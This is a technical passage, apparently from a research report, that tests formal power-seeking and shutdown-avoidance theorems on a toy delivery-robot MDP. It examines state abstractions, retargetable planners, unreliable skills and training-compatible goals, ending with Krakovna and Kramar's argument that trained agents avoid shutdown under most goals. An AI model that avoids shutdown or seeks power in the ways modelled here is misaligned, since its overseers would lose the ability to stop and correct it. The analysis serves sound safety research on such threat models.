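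A result about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. Thorstad points out that shutdown avoidance helps to explain why humans might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. A preference for keeping many outcomes within reach doesn't necessarily favour disempowerment either. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close off possibilities, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. This criticism applies to the ground theorems before any states are merged, and merging doesn't answer it. A robot's preference for a bench over a charging bay doesn't show that it wants to control the building, whether the four benches count as separate states or as one block.

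Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. They compare the count to a vote among the members of an orbit and note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. With nine different rewards, the 2 to 1 vote for working would become a tie if designers were twice as likely to specify each reward function that favours docking. With one off block and one working block, the vote is already tied, so any such difference would decide it.

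A planner that can reward only whole blocks can't represent a reward function that scores X1 and X2 differently once they share a block, so it doesn't count the members of a ground orbit equally. In the orbit with nine different rewards, this excludes all 362,880 members. Those rewards may still affect the planner through an average or its controller, but then the rule for scoring blocks affects the result, as it did above.

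Turner and colleagues add that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may struggle to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Merging states into blocks could make this harder. If a learned map put the bay X1 and the bench A in the same block, no reward function on the blocks could reward being off at X1 more than working at A.

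## Which state abstractions preserve the choices the theorems count

So far the map has merged only terminal states, so it was clear which block each move led to. Real maps also merge corridors, doorways and whole rooms, and two places in the same block may lead to different destinations. The planner's choice on the map can then differ from the best choice in the building. Before relying on a count over block rewards, we need to know when the two choices agree, and whether they still agree after we permute the rewards. Results without a named source are derivations.

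### Mergers that keep the dynamics

The strictest kind of merger is a homomorphism, which the computer scientists Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto defined for MDPs. It consists of the block map φ and, for each ground state s, a translation that assigns an abstract action to every ground action. Each abstract action must have at least one counterpart in every state of the block. Two equations must hold for every state s, action a and block B:

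chance that a leads from s into B = chance that the translated action leads from φ(s) into B

reward of s = reward of φ(s).

Translating actions lets a map merge two rooms that are mirror images, so that turning left in one room is the same abstract action as turning right in the other. A related notion, stochastic bisimulation, merges states that have the same reward and the same chances of moving into each group of merged states. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) reports that the two notions are equally expressive.

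The second equation concerns a particular reward function, but the power-seeking theorems vary the rewards. We can therefore require only the first equation and consider only reward functions that are constant within blocks, since these satisfy the second equation automatically. All the mergers of terminal states in the nine-state example satisfy the first equation. For example, if the four benches form one block, the four actions at h all translate to "go to work".

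Ravindran and Barto later extended homomorphisms to SMDPs, the version a planner with options needs. Corresponding options from two states in the same block must have the same joint probabilities for the next block and the number of steps, and the same expected reward along the way. To cover every reward function that is constant within each block, we can replace the reward condition with a requirement that the two options spend the same expected discounted time in each block while they run. An option's expected reward is the sum of these times, each multiplied by its block's reward, so the two options' expected rewards will match whatever the block rewards are.

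This condition is hard to meet under discounting. If "go to A" takes three steps from one corridor cell and five from another, a map that merges the two cells isn't an exact homomorphism, even though the robot reaches A from both.

### From the blocks back to the building

Suppose the dynamics satisfy the first equation, and the robot carries out an abstract plan by taking, in each ground state, an action that translates to the plan's action. At every time step, its chance of being in each block is then the same in the building as on the map, so summing the ground visit distribution over the states in each block gives exactly the abstract visit distribution.

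The reverse is harder to show because a ground policy can act differently in two states of the same block. Suppose the lab has two entrances, both of which lead to all four benches, and going right leads the robot to each entrance half the time. A ground policy might go to A from one entrance and to B from the other. No abstract plan can do this, because it assigns one action to each block. But the policy's visit distribution, added up within each block, is the average of the distributions for two abstract plans, "go to A" and "go to B".

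In general, every ground visit distribution, summed within each block, is a convex combination of abstract visit distributions. For any reward function that is constant on each block, the optimal values in the ground and abstract problems satisfy the same equation, so no ground policy can do better than the best abstract plan. The convex-combination claim then follows from the same hyperplane argument as for options.

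An average is never uniquely best, so the extra ground policies don't affect which choices are optimal. Going right is therefore optimal in the building exactly when it is optimal on the map. If a theorem shows that going right is optimal on the map for most block reward functions, then it is also optimal in the building for most of them.

We are still counting the reward functions in the orbit of the blocks. As we saw, when the map keeps the two bays separate and merges the benches, docking is optimal for 480 of the 720 ways to assign six different rewards to its blocks. This is also true in the building. The result is consistent with the theorems about the ground MDP, because the 720 reward functions come from six ground orbits, one for each reward that the benches might share. In each ground orbit of 15,120 reward functions, at least twice as many favour the benches as the bays, but the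 map can represent only 120 of the 15,120.

Merging can also make a theorem apply where it didn't before. Suppose that a working robot's arm drifts through three postures, spending a third of its time in each whatever the robot does, so that the building has 17 ground states. Working at A spreads its long-run weight over three of them, while docking in X1 puts all its weight on one, so no permutation matches them and Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. The theorem's conclusion can also fail. In the orbit with twelve rewards of 1 and five of 0, docking gives the higher average reward in 729 members and working in 455.

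If the map merges the three postures at each bench, the dynamics satisfy the first equation and the abstract model is the same as the nine-state example. Then, in every block orbit of reward functions that ignore posture, working is better for at least twice as many of them as it is worse for, unless the orbit is all ties.

Some published methods assume block-constant rewards. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) analyses tasks in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a goal state, and assumes that each block contains either only goal states or none. On a map that merges the four benches into one block, this assumption allows the goal "reach any bench" but rules out "reach bench A".

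### A block with two entrances

The first equation can easily fail. Suppose the lab has two entrances, h1 and h2, and the map merges them into one block, H. The robot can reach all four benches from h1 but only A from h2, and going right from s0 always leads to h2. The engineers draw an arrow from H to every bench the robot can reach from at least one entrance.

Their map has nine blocks and is identical to the nine-state example, so the theorems apply to it. Under average reward, when the rewards all differ, the count is again 2 to 1 for working. But in the building, a robot can reach only one bench by going right and two bays by going left, so docking is optimal for twice as many reward functions as working.

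A planner that uses this map moves right in two thirds of cases, expecting to reach the best of four benches, but always ends up at A. In half of those cases it would have done better to dock. Someone who watched only the robot's first move would see the tendency the theorems predict. The robot stays on for most reward functions, but only because its map is wrong.

Abel's weighting function would reduce the error but not remove it. Suppose that the commands for B, C and D lead to A when the robot gives them at h2, and that the map gives each entrance a weight of one half. The command for B then appears to lead to B half the time and to A half the time. With independent terminal rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, going right looks best in 11 of 24 cases, or about 46%. It would look best in 67% of cases if the map put all the weight on h1, and in 33% if it put all the weight on h2. The correct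 figure is 33%, because the robot always enters through h2. Abel similarly notes that where an action seems to lead in his hallway example depends on the weights.

A merger that fails the first equation may still be harmless. If going right always led to h1, the map with four arrows would be correct about every journey from s0, even though h1 and h2 would still have different exits. *Realizable Abstractions* allows for this by requiring, for each abstract action, an option that performs nearly as well as the map predicts from every entry state. An entry state is one through which the robot can enter the block from the previous block. Performance includes both the discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring block and the reward collected on the way.

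If going right leads to h2, no option can take the robot from its entry state to B, so the map with four arrows fails this condition unless we tolerate an error as large as the predicted transition. If going right leads to h1, the map meets the condition with no error. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti prove that every homomorphism meets their condition, and that some abstractions that are not homomorphisms also meet it.

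Their condition also accounts for travel time. In one of their grid worlds, with γ = 0.95, the exit of a block is 11 steps from one entry state and 21 from another, so the discounted chances of reaching it are about 0.57 and 0.34. One abstract transition can't represent both accurately, so they let the map's predictions depend on the previous block as well as the current one. This helps when different previous blocks lead to different entry states.

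### Abstractions built for one reward function

Many methods merge states because a particular task doesn't require the robot to tell them apart. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted such methods into five classes, which Abel lists from the strictest to the loosest. States in the same block must have

- the same rewards and the same chances of moving into each block;
- the same value for each action under every policy;
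- the same optimal value for each action;
- the same optimal action, with the same value;
- the same optimal action.

Li and colleagues proved that planning with any of the first four preserves an optimal policy, while planning with the fifth sometimes doesn't. All five classes depend on the reward function. The strictest class has a separate condition on the dynamics, which we can keep when the rewards change. The other four combine the reward function and the dynamics in the values or the choice of action.

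The nine-state example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at A and 0 everywhere else, shows what can go wrong. States l, X1, X2, B, C and D have an optimal value of 0 for every action. A map that merges states with equal optimal action values puts these six in one block, Z, and keeps s0, h and A separate. The map loses no value for this reward function, because the planner goes right and then to A, as the ground agent does.

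If the map stays the same but the reward of 1 moves from A to B, the reward of Z with equal weights is 1/6. Going left takes the robot into Z immediately, for an estimated value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) × 1/6 = 1.5. Going right and then into Z takes one step longer, for an estimated value of 1.35. The planner therefore goes left and docks, which has a true value of 0, although going to B would have been worth 8.1.

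Across the nine-member orbit with a single reward of 1, the ground agent favours right by 5 to 3, as we found earlier, but the planner with the fixed map favours left by 6 to 2. The planner prefers left in the six cases where the reward is in Z and right when the reward is at h or A. The two choices tie when the reward is at s0. The map therefore gives the wrong count across the orbit, even though it is exact for the reward function it was built for.

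The engineers could instead build a new map for each reward function. Every planner would then choose optimally, and the count would return to 5 to 3. But building each map would require the optimal action values of the ground MDP, so the abstraction would contribute nothing to the proof. Abel similarly points out that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour first, which defeats their purpose.

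Han and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, merge states in a world of rooms and objects if their optimal action values are approximately equal for the task of finding a key. The merged states can't be reused for the task of finding a star.

### Merging by features

Han and Tschiatschek propose an alternative that doesn't depend on one task. They describe each state and action with a list of numbers called features, which might record whether the agent has picked up a key or opened a door. An option's successor features are the expected discounted totals of these numbers while the option runs. Their successor homomorphism merges two states if corresponding options started from them have nearly the same successor features and nearly the same discounted chances of ending in each block.

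The reward function enters only afterwards, as a list of weights w on the features. For every reward that is linear in the features, they prove that the best abstract policy falls short of the best policy over the ground options by at most

2κ/(1−γ)²,

where κ grows with the size of w, the mismatch in features, the mismatch in transitions and the number of blocks. If both mismatches are zero, nothing is lost under any such reward. The comparison is with the best plan that the given options allow, so the bound doesn't include losses from missing options.

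This result can support a claim about a whole orbit if we give each block its own feature, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside. The successor features of an option are then the discounted times it spends in each block, which are the quantities we needed for the semi-Markov homomorphism. The weights w are the block rewards. Permuting them reorders the entries of w without changing its size, so the same bound holds for every member of the orbit.

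With fewer features, a permutation may produce a reward function that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the only two features are "off" and "working". Every linear reward function then gives A and B the same reward, so giving A the reward of X1 without changing B's produces a function outside the family. We can still swap the weights of the two features, but then the split is even, as it was with one off block and one working block.

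### When the map is only approximately right

An engineer's map rarely matches the building exactly. Suppose the planner's estimates of the best value from going left and from going right are each wrong by at most ε. If the true value of going right exceeds that of going left by more than 2ε, the planner still goes right, because at worst it underestimates right by ε and overestimates left by ε. If the gap is smaller, it may go left instead.

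The swap argument still works for the clear cases. The earlier chain of inequalities implies that if a reward function favours left by some margin, its partner favours right by at least that margin. So for any ε, at least as many members of an orbit clearly favour right as clearly favour left.

The close cases have no such guarantee, and in the worst case the planner goes left in all of them. The table shows how large this effect is in the nine-state example under average reward, with terminal rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

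| Error ε | Right ahead by more than 2ε | Left ahead by more than 2ε | Too close to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 11% | 50% |

If the error is at most about 0.056, the planner must go right in at least half of cases. With an error of 0.1, we know only that it does so in between 39% and 89% of cases. If the errors were random, many would cancel out, and the true share would probably stay close to two thirds. But errors from merging can be lopsided, as they were when the planner averaged rewards within blocks and most of its mistakes led to docking.

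With a fixed error, a tendency can fail to hold in every orbit. For example, an orbit's nine rewards might run from 0.500 to 0.508 in steps of 0.001. If ε = 0.01, any two rewards differ by less than 2ε, so a planner could dock under all 362,880 reward functions without exceeding the permitted error. This problem is less severe if the errors come only from slightly wrong transition probabilities, because those errors shrink along with the differences between rewards.

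### The published bounds

Theorems about approximate abstractions usually bound the value loss, which is how much less value the robot gets by carrying out the abstract policy than by following the ground optimum. A policy with a small loss can still make a different choice from the optimal one. If docking is worth 5.0 and working 5.1, a planner that docks loses only 0.1, but its choice is counted for docking instead of working. If the loss is at most τ, we can be sure that the policy makes the optimal choice only when the values of the two choices differ by more than τ.

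The last column of the table compares the bounds on the nine-state example at γ = 0.9, with uniform terminal rewards as above and no reward elsewhere. The best journey is then worth at most 8.1, and a planner whose loss is at most about 0.91 is certain to go right in at least half of cases. The column gives the largest error for which each bound guarantees this.

| Source and what must nearly match | Bound | Rewards covered | Largest error |
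|---|---|---|---|
| Abel: optimal action values within a block, to within ε | 2ε·R_max/(1−γ)² | one reward function | ε = 0.0045 |
| Abel: rewards (ε_r) and transitions (ε_p) of an approximate homomorphism | 2/(1−γ) · (ε_r + γ·R_max·ε_p/(2(1−γ))) | all block-constant rewards, with ε_r = 0 | ε_p = 0.010 |
| Han and Tschiatschek: successor features and transitions | 2κ/(1−γ)² | all rewards linear in the features | κ = 0.0045 |
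| *Realizable Abstractions*: rewards (α) and discounted chances (β) of moving between n blocks | (α(1−γ̄) + βn)/((1−γ)²(1−γ̄)) | one reward function as stated | β = 0.0001, with α = 0 |

Here R_max is the highest possible reward, and γ̄ is the discount rate on the map, which we also take to be 0.9. These are worst-case guarantees, so a planner with much larger errors may still choose well. In Abel's experiments with approximate state abstraction, looser merging consistently gave fewer blocks and a greater loss, but value fell faster in some tasks than in others.

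The bound for equal action values comes from the same doubling as above. Abel shows that if action values within a block differ by at most ε, the action values on the map are within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones. The planner's chosen action can then be worse than the best action by at most twice that amount. The planner can repeat this mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ). A permutation changes the optimal action values, so the engineers would have to check ε again for each member of the orbit.

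Abel's bound for approximate homomorphisms is part of a theorem about blocks combined with options, where each option can start anywhere in one block and stops when the robot leaves it. The theorem also covers three other classes, in which every block has at least one option similar to the optimal option there in its value, its model or its distribution over exits and times. The last of these results applies only to tasks where reaching a goal ends the episode. In all three classes, the optimal option is defined for one reward function. If that reward is permuted, the robot may need to leave the block by another door, so the option set must also contain a good match for the new optimal option. The approximate homomorphism is easier to reuse, because ε_p depends only on the dynamics and ε_r is zero for any reward that is constant within each block.

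The theorem bounds the loss of the best policy that the blocks and options can represent, but the planner might not find that policy. In block H, for example, a policy with no loss exists if the robot has an option that goes to the best reachable bench from either entrance. But a planner that relies on the map with four arrows goes right in a third of cases where it should dock.

*Realizable Abstractions* bounds the loss of the policy that the planner gets by solving the map and carrying out the result. The bound requires a second assumption, that the map is optimistic, meaning it never underestimates what an option can achieve. There can be infinitely many ground states, as long as there are finitely many blocks. The theorem is stated for one reward function, but we can extend it to block-constant rewards, because an option earns the block's reward multiplied by the discounted time the robot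 spends in the block. If the map's predictions are accurate to within α when every block has reward 1, they are accurate to within α for all block rewards between 0 and 1, with the same options. Optimism carries over in the same way, so checking both assumptions once, with every block's reward set to 1, is enough for the whole orbit.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, aim to build an abstract model that an agent can reuse for many tasks. They require that the abstract state contain enough information to predict whether each option can start and where it will end. They place no condition on the rewards, because such a condition would limit how much the model could leave out. If the requirement holds exactly, the value of any abstract policy in the model equals its average value over the ground states that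 the abstract state might stand for.

For a map with finitely many abstract states, they prove that this is possible only if each option ends in the same distribution of states wherever it starts. The option "go to A" meets this condition if the robot always stops in the same position at the bench. The option "move one metre forward" doesn't, so their method uses continuous abstract states.

They also prove a bound for approximate maps. If the predicted distribution over end states is wrong by a total of at most δ, and the predicted reward of an option by at most ρ, then for any abstract policy the value of an option on the map is within

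(ρ + γ·V_max·δ)/(1−γ)

of its ground value, where V_max is the highest possible value. Doubling this gives the gap beyond which the choices agree. In the example above, with ρ = 0, the bound guarantees a majority for going right up to δ of about 0.005. The error δ is the same for every reward function, but ρ isn't, even when rewards are constant within blocks. An option might end in the same place from two merged states and pass through different blocks on the way, so its reward would depend on where the robot started.

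Their experiments tested whether one learned map could serve several goals. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved through a maze using eight options, one for each compass direction. Its full state had 29 numbers, including the positions of its joints, and the learned abstract state mainly preserved the robot's position in the maze and the orientation of its body. The researchers trained the map once, then used it to plan for nine goals, each defined by where the robot should end up, updating only the estimate of the goal reward. A reward for holding one leg in a particular position would depend on information that the map had largely discarded, so a count over the rewards this map can represent would leave such goals out.

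## Retargetability when a planner sets subgoals for fixed skills

So far the planner has chosen the best plan, or nearly the best, that its options and map allow. Many real planners don't optimize this hard. A planner might accept any subgoal that scores well enough, and its controller might then fail to carry it out. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to keep outcomes within reach requires only that permuting the parameters of the decision procedure can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, not that the choice be optimal. They call such a procedure retargetable. As before, results without a named source are derived in this report.

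### Three conditions and a count

Let θ be the parameter that the engineers set, usually a reward function but possibly any list whose entries can be permuted. Let f(work | θ) be the probability that the robot ends up at a bench, and f(off | θ) the probability that it ends up in a bay.

The procedure is simply retargetable from off to work if a single permutation turns every θ that makes off more likely than work into one that makes work more likely than off. Every orbit then contains at least as many θ that make work more likely as θ that make off more likely, by the swap argument.

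The stronger version, the multiple-permutation theorem from earlier, uses n permutations, σ₁ to σₙ, and puts three conditions on them. For every θ in the orbit that makes off more likely:

- each of the n permutations produces a parameter that makes work more likely;
- the procedure accepts every parameter produced in this way;
- two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit.

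The proof works by counting. Let L be the set of orbit members that favour off. Applying σ₁ to every member of L gives a set of the same size, because a permutation never sends two different parameters to the same one. By the first two conditions, everything in that set is a permitted parameter that favours work. The same is true for σ₂ through σₙ, and by the third condition the n sets don't overlap. So at least n times as many orbit members favour work as favour off.

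The two swaps described earlier meet all three conditions for an optimal planner in the nine-state example under average reward. One swaps the bays with A and B, and the other swaps the bays with C and D.

The definition of "retargetable" is weaker than the word's ordinary meaning. A robot that picks a terminal state at random is retargetable from off to work, although one that always docks is not. The random robot works with probability 4/6 whatever the rewards are, so no θ favours off and the conditions hold vacuously. Turner and Tadepalli call this case trivial. So even if most parameters favour working, the robot may not respond to its parameters at all.

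### Satisficers and other ways of choosing

To find out which procedures qualify, Turner and Tadepalli consider every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available plans. Under average reward, a plan's expected utility is its recurrent distribution multiplied by the rewards. Such a rule does not depend on labels, so swapping the rewards of X1 and A also swaps the robot's probabilities of choosing them.

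They prove that every such rule favours the larger set by at least n to 1 in every orbit if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. Each swap must also leave the other copies in place and the full set of plans unchanged. The two swaps above meet these requirements for the six terminal states, so the guaranteed ratio is at least 2 to 1.

One such rule is satisficing, in which the agent picks at random among all plans whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the nine rewards are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and the threshold is 7. The planner ignores any high reward at s0, l or h, and picks at random among the terminal states that have a 7, 8 or 9. Working is more likely than docking in 198,720 members of the orbit and less likely in 56,160. In the other 108,000, the two are equally likely or no terminal state reaches the threshold. The ratio is about 3.5 to 1, which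 is higher than for an optimal planner. But this count includes every member in which working is more likely, even those in which the robot still docks a third of the time.

The theorem also covers agents that choose the plan with the lowest utility, agents that are more likely to choose better plans but don't always choose the best, and agents that draw k plans at random and choose the best of them. The last kind resembles a planner that considers only a few candidate subgoals at each decision.

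The draws have to be uniform, though. If the robot's software proposes each bay with probability 1/4 and each bench with probability 1/8, a planner that takes the first proposal docks half the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of plans, but they also assume a uniform distribution over plans. They conjecture that the result extends to other distributions in which every member of the larger set is at least as likely as every member of the smaller one. The robot's proposal probabilities don't meet that condition, because each bench is less likely than each bay.

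### The planner and controller as one system

A planner can change its subgoal without changing what the robot does. To apply the theorem to the whole robot, we have to combine the planner's choice with the controller's performance:

f(work | θ) = the sum over subgoals g of (chance that the planner picks g under θ) × (chance that the controller, given g, ends at a bench).

Because the skills are fixed, permuting the goal changes only which subgoals the planner sets. This retargets the robot only if the planner can represent the permuted goal and the controller can carry out the new subgoals.

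Suppose a planner accepts one destination at a time from a menu of X1, X2 and A, and the controller has learned to reach all six terminal states. Changing the goal from X1 to C would send the robot to a bench, but C isn't on the menu, so the second condition fails. Two of the three available goals lead to docking. That is the same count as when options are missing, although here the robot has every skill it needs.

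Even with a full menu, there can be goals that no permutation changes. If every state has the same reward, permuting the rewards does nothing. A planner that docks under a constant reward function therefore isn't retargetable over any parameter set that includes that function. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the all-zero reward from part of their analysis for this reason.

How a planner breaks ties can matter for other goals too. Suppose the planner docks whenever a bay ties for best. In the nine-member orbit with a single reward of 1, the robot works in four cases and docks in five, because it also docks when the reward is at s0, l or h. With two rewards of 1 and seven of 0, the orbit splits evenly, 18 to 18. With nine different rewards there are no ties, and the split stays at 2 to 1 in favor of working. A default of docking therefore has the most effect on goals that single out a few states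 and give the rest equal reward.

### When some skills are less reliable

Now suppose the planner can be given any reward function, but its skills differ in reliability. Docking always works, while each attempt to reach a bench succeeds with probability q. A failed attempt leaves the robot stuck with a reward of 0 from then on. The planner has an accurate model of these outcomes and maximizes expected average reward. The six terminal rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

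As before, M₄ is the highest bench reward and M₂ the higher bay reward. Trying for the best bench is worth q·M₄, so the planner chooses it when M₂ is below q·M₄. This is the earlier condition for a distant lab with q in place of γ⁸, so

chance that the planner chooses a bench = (2/3)·q².

At q = 0.6 this is 24%, compared with 67% for perfect skills. It falls below one half when q is under about 0.87, so the majority is lost if the controller reaches the benches only 85 times in 100, even though the building, the goals and the menu of subgoals are unchanged.

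The difference in reliability between the skills matters, not their overall level. If docking and the bench skills all succeed with probability 0.6, both sides lose the same fraction of their value, and the planner again chooses a bench in two thirds of cases. If the bench skills always work and only docking is limited to 0.6, it chooses a bench in about 96% of cases. One reliable bench skill can also recover part of the loss. If docking always works, one bench is fully reliable and the robot reaches the other three 60% of the time, the planner chooses a bench in 41% of cases.

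Uneven skill breaks the symmetry the theorem needs, just as random slips on the way to a bench did earlier. In the orbit with a single reward of 1, the planner still chooses benches over bays by 4 to 2 for any q above 0. In the orbit with one reward of 0 and the rest 1, it docks in all nine cases for any q below 1, because at least one bay offers a guaranteed reward of 1.

The problem remains when the planner satisfices. With q = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, a satisficer chooses a bench in 32% of cases and a bay in 56%. In the remaining 12%, no subgoal reaches the threshold, so the robot's behaviour depends on its default.

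These figures depend heavily on what happens after a failure. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) tested a small problem in which failure does almost no harm. An agent starts in the second of six states in a row, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Moving left always works, while moving right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it visits the sixth state before the episode ends, and 0.01 if it doesn't.

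An agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state one time in five, for an average reward of about 0.21. The planner, which could set any of the six states as a subgoal, averaged around 0.13. An ordinary learning agent without subgoals settled at 0.01. A failed attempt earns the same 0.01 as not trying, so trying is worthwhile even though it usually fails.

The delivery robot might similarly be able to return to the corridor and dock after a failed attempt. Trying for a bench is then worth q·M₄ + (1−q)·M₂, which exceeds M₂ exactly when M₄ does, whatever the value of q. The table compares this with two other consequences of failure.

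| Chance q of reaching a bench | Failure pays 0 | Failure leads to an extra state with its own uniform reward | Robot can go back and dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 62% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 39% | 67% |

The percentages give the chance that the planner tries for a bench, not the chance that the robot reaches one. In the last column at q = 0.6, the robot ends up working in only 40% of cases. Under the theorem, two thirds of the reward functions would still count in favour of working, because each makes working more likely than docking (60% to 40%). Once q falls below one half, docking is more likely under every reward function, even though the planner tries for a bench as often as before.

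If the robot can instead keep retrying at the lab entrance until it succeeds, the planner again chooses a bench in 67% of cases under average reward. Retries take time, so under discounting the share falls to 59% when γ = 0.9, q = 0.6, each attempt takes one step, and the entrance gives no reward.

### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish procedures that are retargetable across immediate actions from those that are retargetable across final outcomes. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses dangerous rooms and collects treasure. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, four times as many reward assignments lead it to choose another action as lead it to choose down.

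But suppose the agent would die unless it first went down. Most reward functions over states would then favour going down, because every later outcome except death requires it. The two ways of counting therefore predict opposite first moves. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

A subgoal names an outcome, but choosing one is also an action, and which of the two a permutation retargets depends on what the engineers reward. If they reward the planner for where the robot ends up, permuting the rewards retargets outcomes. If they score the instruction itself, permuting the scores retargets actions. The controller's reliability then doesn't affect the planner's choice, so the planner could keep choosing "go to A" even if the robot never arrived.

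The difference appears when several subgoals lead to the same place. Suppose the menu offers three docking speeds for each of the two bays and one subgoal for each of the four benches, so six subgoals lead to a bay and four to a bench. If every subgoal has a different score, docking is favored 6 to 4. But if rewards depend only on the terminal state, not on docking speed, benches are still favored 4 to 2.

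### Subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also ask how often an agent leaves the first room of the game. They first consider an agent that chooses which screen it will see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens require leaving than staying, so most reward functions over screens favour leaving. The guaranteed ratio of reward functions that favour leaving to those that favour staying is roughly the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't.

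People rarely specify a separate reward for every screen, so the paper also covers rewards that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds. Such a reward has four numbers to permute, one for each type of item. If all four are positive, the guaranteed ratio falls to 3 to 1, because the first room contains only a key and the other three items are elsewhere. The agent and the game are the same in both cases, but the guarantee is weaker because there are fewer goals to permute.

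An agent that learns by trial and error must also discover how to leave the first room. Suppose its training algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay there. Swapping the two values makes it leave to fetch the sword, so the training procedure is simply retargetable. An algorithm that never finds the way out of the first room can't respond to the swap by fetching the sword.

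Turner and Tadepalli place DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, in the second group. They infer this from its published score of zero, which means it never picked up the key it needed to open a door, and did not test it with permuted rewards. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that later solved the game, to be much more retargetable because it can find distant items and remember the way back. This argument about exploration is plausible, but they did not test it either.

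Years before Go-Explore, Kulkarni and colleagues had made progress on the game by adding a planner. The planner network took the screen as input and picked an object as a subgoal, such as the key, a door or a ladder. A second network, the controller, chose joystick actions until it reached the object or the episode ended. An internal critic rewarded the controller for reaching the subgoal, while the planner learned from the game's score. The researchers built the object detector by hand.

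The controller first trained for about 2.3 million steps on randomly chosen subgoals, then both networks trained together for another 2 million. The system learned to fetch the key, worth 100 points, and open a door, worth 300, scoring about 400 points per episode. The reported scores for earlier systems are 0 for basic DQN and 4.16 for Gorila, the previous best.

The experiment shows that subgoals can help an agent reach outcomes that a flat learner didn't find. It doesn't show how retargetable the system was, because the researchers never permuted the game's rewards. The first phase of training taught the controller to reach objects whether or not they scored points. To test this, one could freeze the controller after that phase, move the key's 100 points to a ladder and retrain only the planner.

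The result would probably depend on when the researchers froze the controller. During joint training, the controller first learned to reach easier subgoals, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and only later the key and the bottom ladders. If they froze it early, they might be able to retarget the system from the key to the middle ladder but not from the middle ladder to the key. Researchers who run a permutation test on a hierarchical agent should therefore report each skill's success rate alongside the planner's choices. Otherwise, a planner that ignores its new goal could look the same as one that pursues the goal with a poor controller.

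Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The robot fits this in one respect. When failure is worth 0, raising q from 0.6 to 1 increases how often the planner chooses a bench from 24% of cases to 67%, with no change in its goals. But this happens because the new skill is on the side with more outcomes. If docking had been the robot's weak skill, the same amount of practice would have made docking more common.

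### Subgoals without a finite list

Some planners give the controller a subgoal as a list of real numbers, such as a position in a learned map, rather than choosing one from a finite set. The controller then tries to reach the matching situation. The definitions above permute a finite number of items, but a continuum of subgoals gives infinitely many rewards to rearrange, so "at least twice as many" may no longer have a clear meaning.

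The swap argument could support either conclusion when subgoals are continuous, so the problem is not only one of notation. In a finite building, the four benches contain a copy of the two bays, but not the reverse. Now let a subgoal be a number z between 0 and 1, where values below 1/3 lead to places in the dock room and the rest lead to places in the lab. Each number below 1/3 can be paired with a different number above it, with some left over. Each number above 1/3 can also be paired with a different number below it, because an interval contains as many points as any smaller interval. Each side therefore contains a copy of the other.

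Measuring lengths instead of counting points would give the lab twice the length of the dock room, but this ratio depends on how the network represents the subgoals. If a network represented the same subgoals by the square root of z, the boundary would move from 0.33 to about 0.58. The dock room would then have more than half the length, although the robot could go to exactly the same places.

One can also divide the space into a finite number of regions and permute the rewards among them. The proof then works as it does for blocks, but the ratio depends on where the engineers draw the boundaries. The planner must also be able to represent the permuted goals. If its reward varies smoothly across the map, swapping the rewards of two distant regions may create sudden jumps that the planner can't represent. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their counting theorem doesn't itself assume a finite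 environment, but they don't see how to apply it to cases such as partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Goals that an agent learns in training

All these counts include goals that training might have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only what they call training-compatible goals, the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent might learn the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level. Both goals fit its behaviour in training, but they lead to different behaviour when someone moves the coin.

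Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that no state from training is reachable from there. Permuting the rewards of unfamiliar states therefore leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal, so the permuted goal is still training-compatible, which satisfies the second of the three conditions.

For the first, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, unlike the terminal states of Turner and colleagues, which keep giving reward. If all rewards are non-negative and the expected discounted number of visits to the other state is above 1, the swap makes shutdown suboptimal. With n such states, at least n times as many training-compatible goals favour carrying on as favour shutting down, so they conclude that the agent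 avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of these goals.

Suppose the delivery robot is in an unfamiliar building with one immediate shutdown action and a lab entrance that leads to four benches. If it reaches a bench and stays there, it makes γ/(1−γ) discounted visits, which is more than 1 when γ is above 1/2. All four benches then qualify, and the majority is 4/5.

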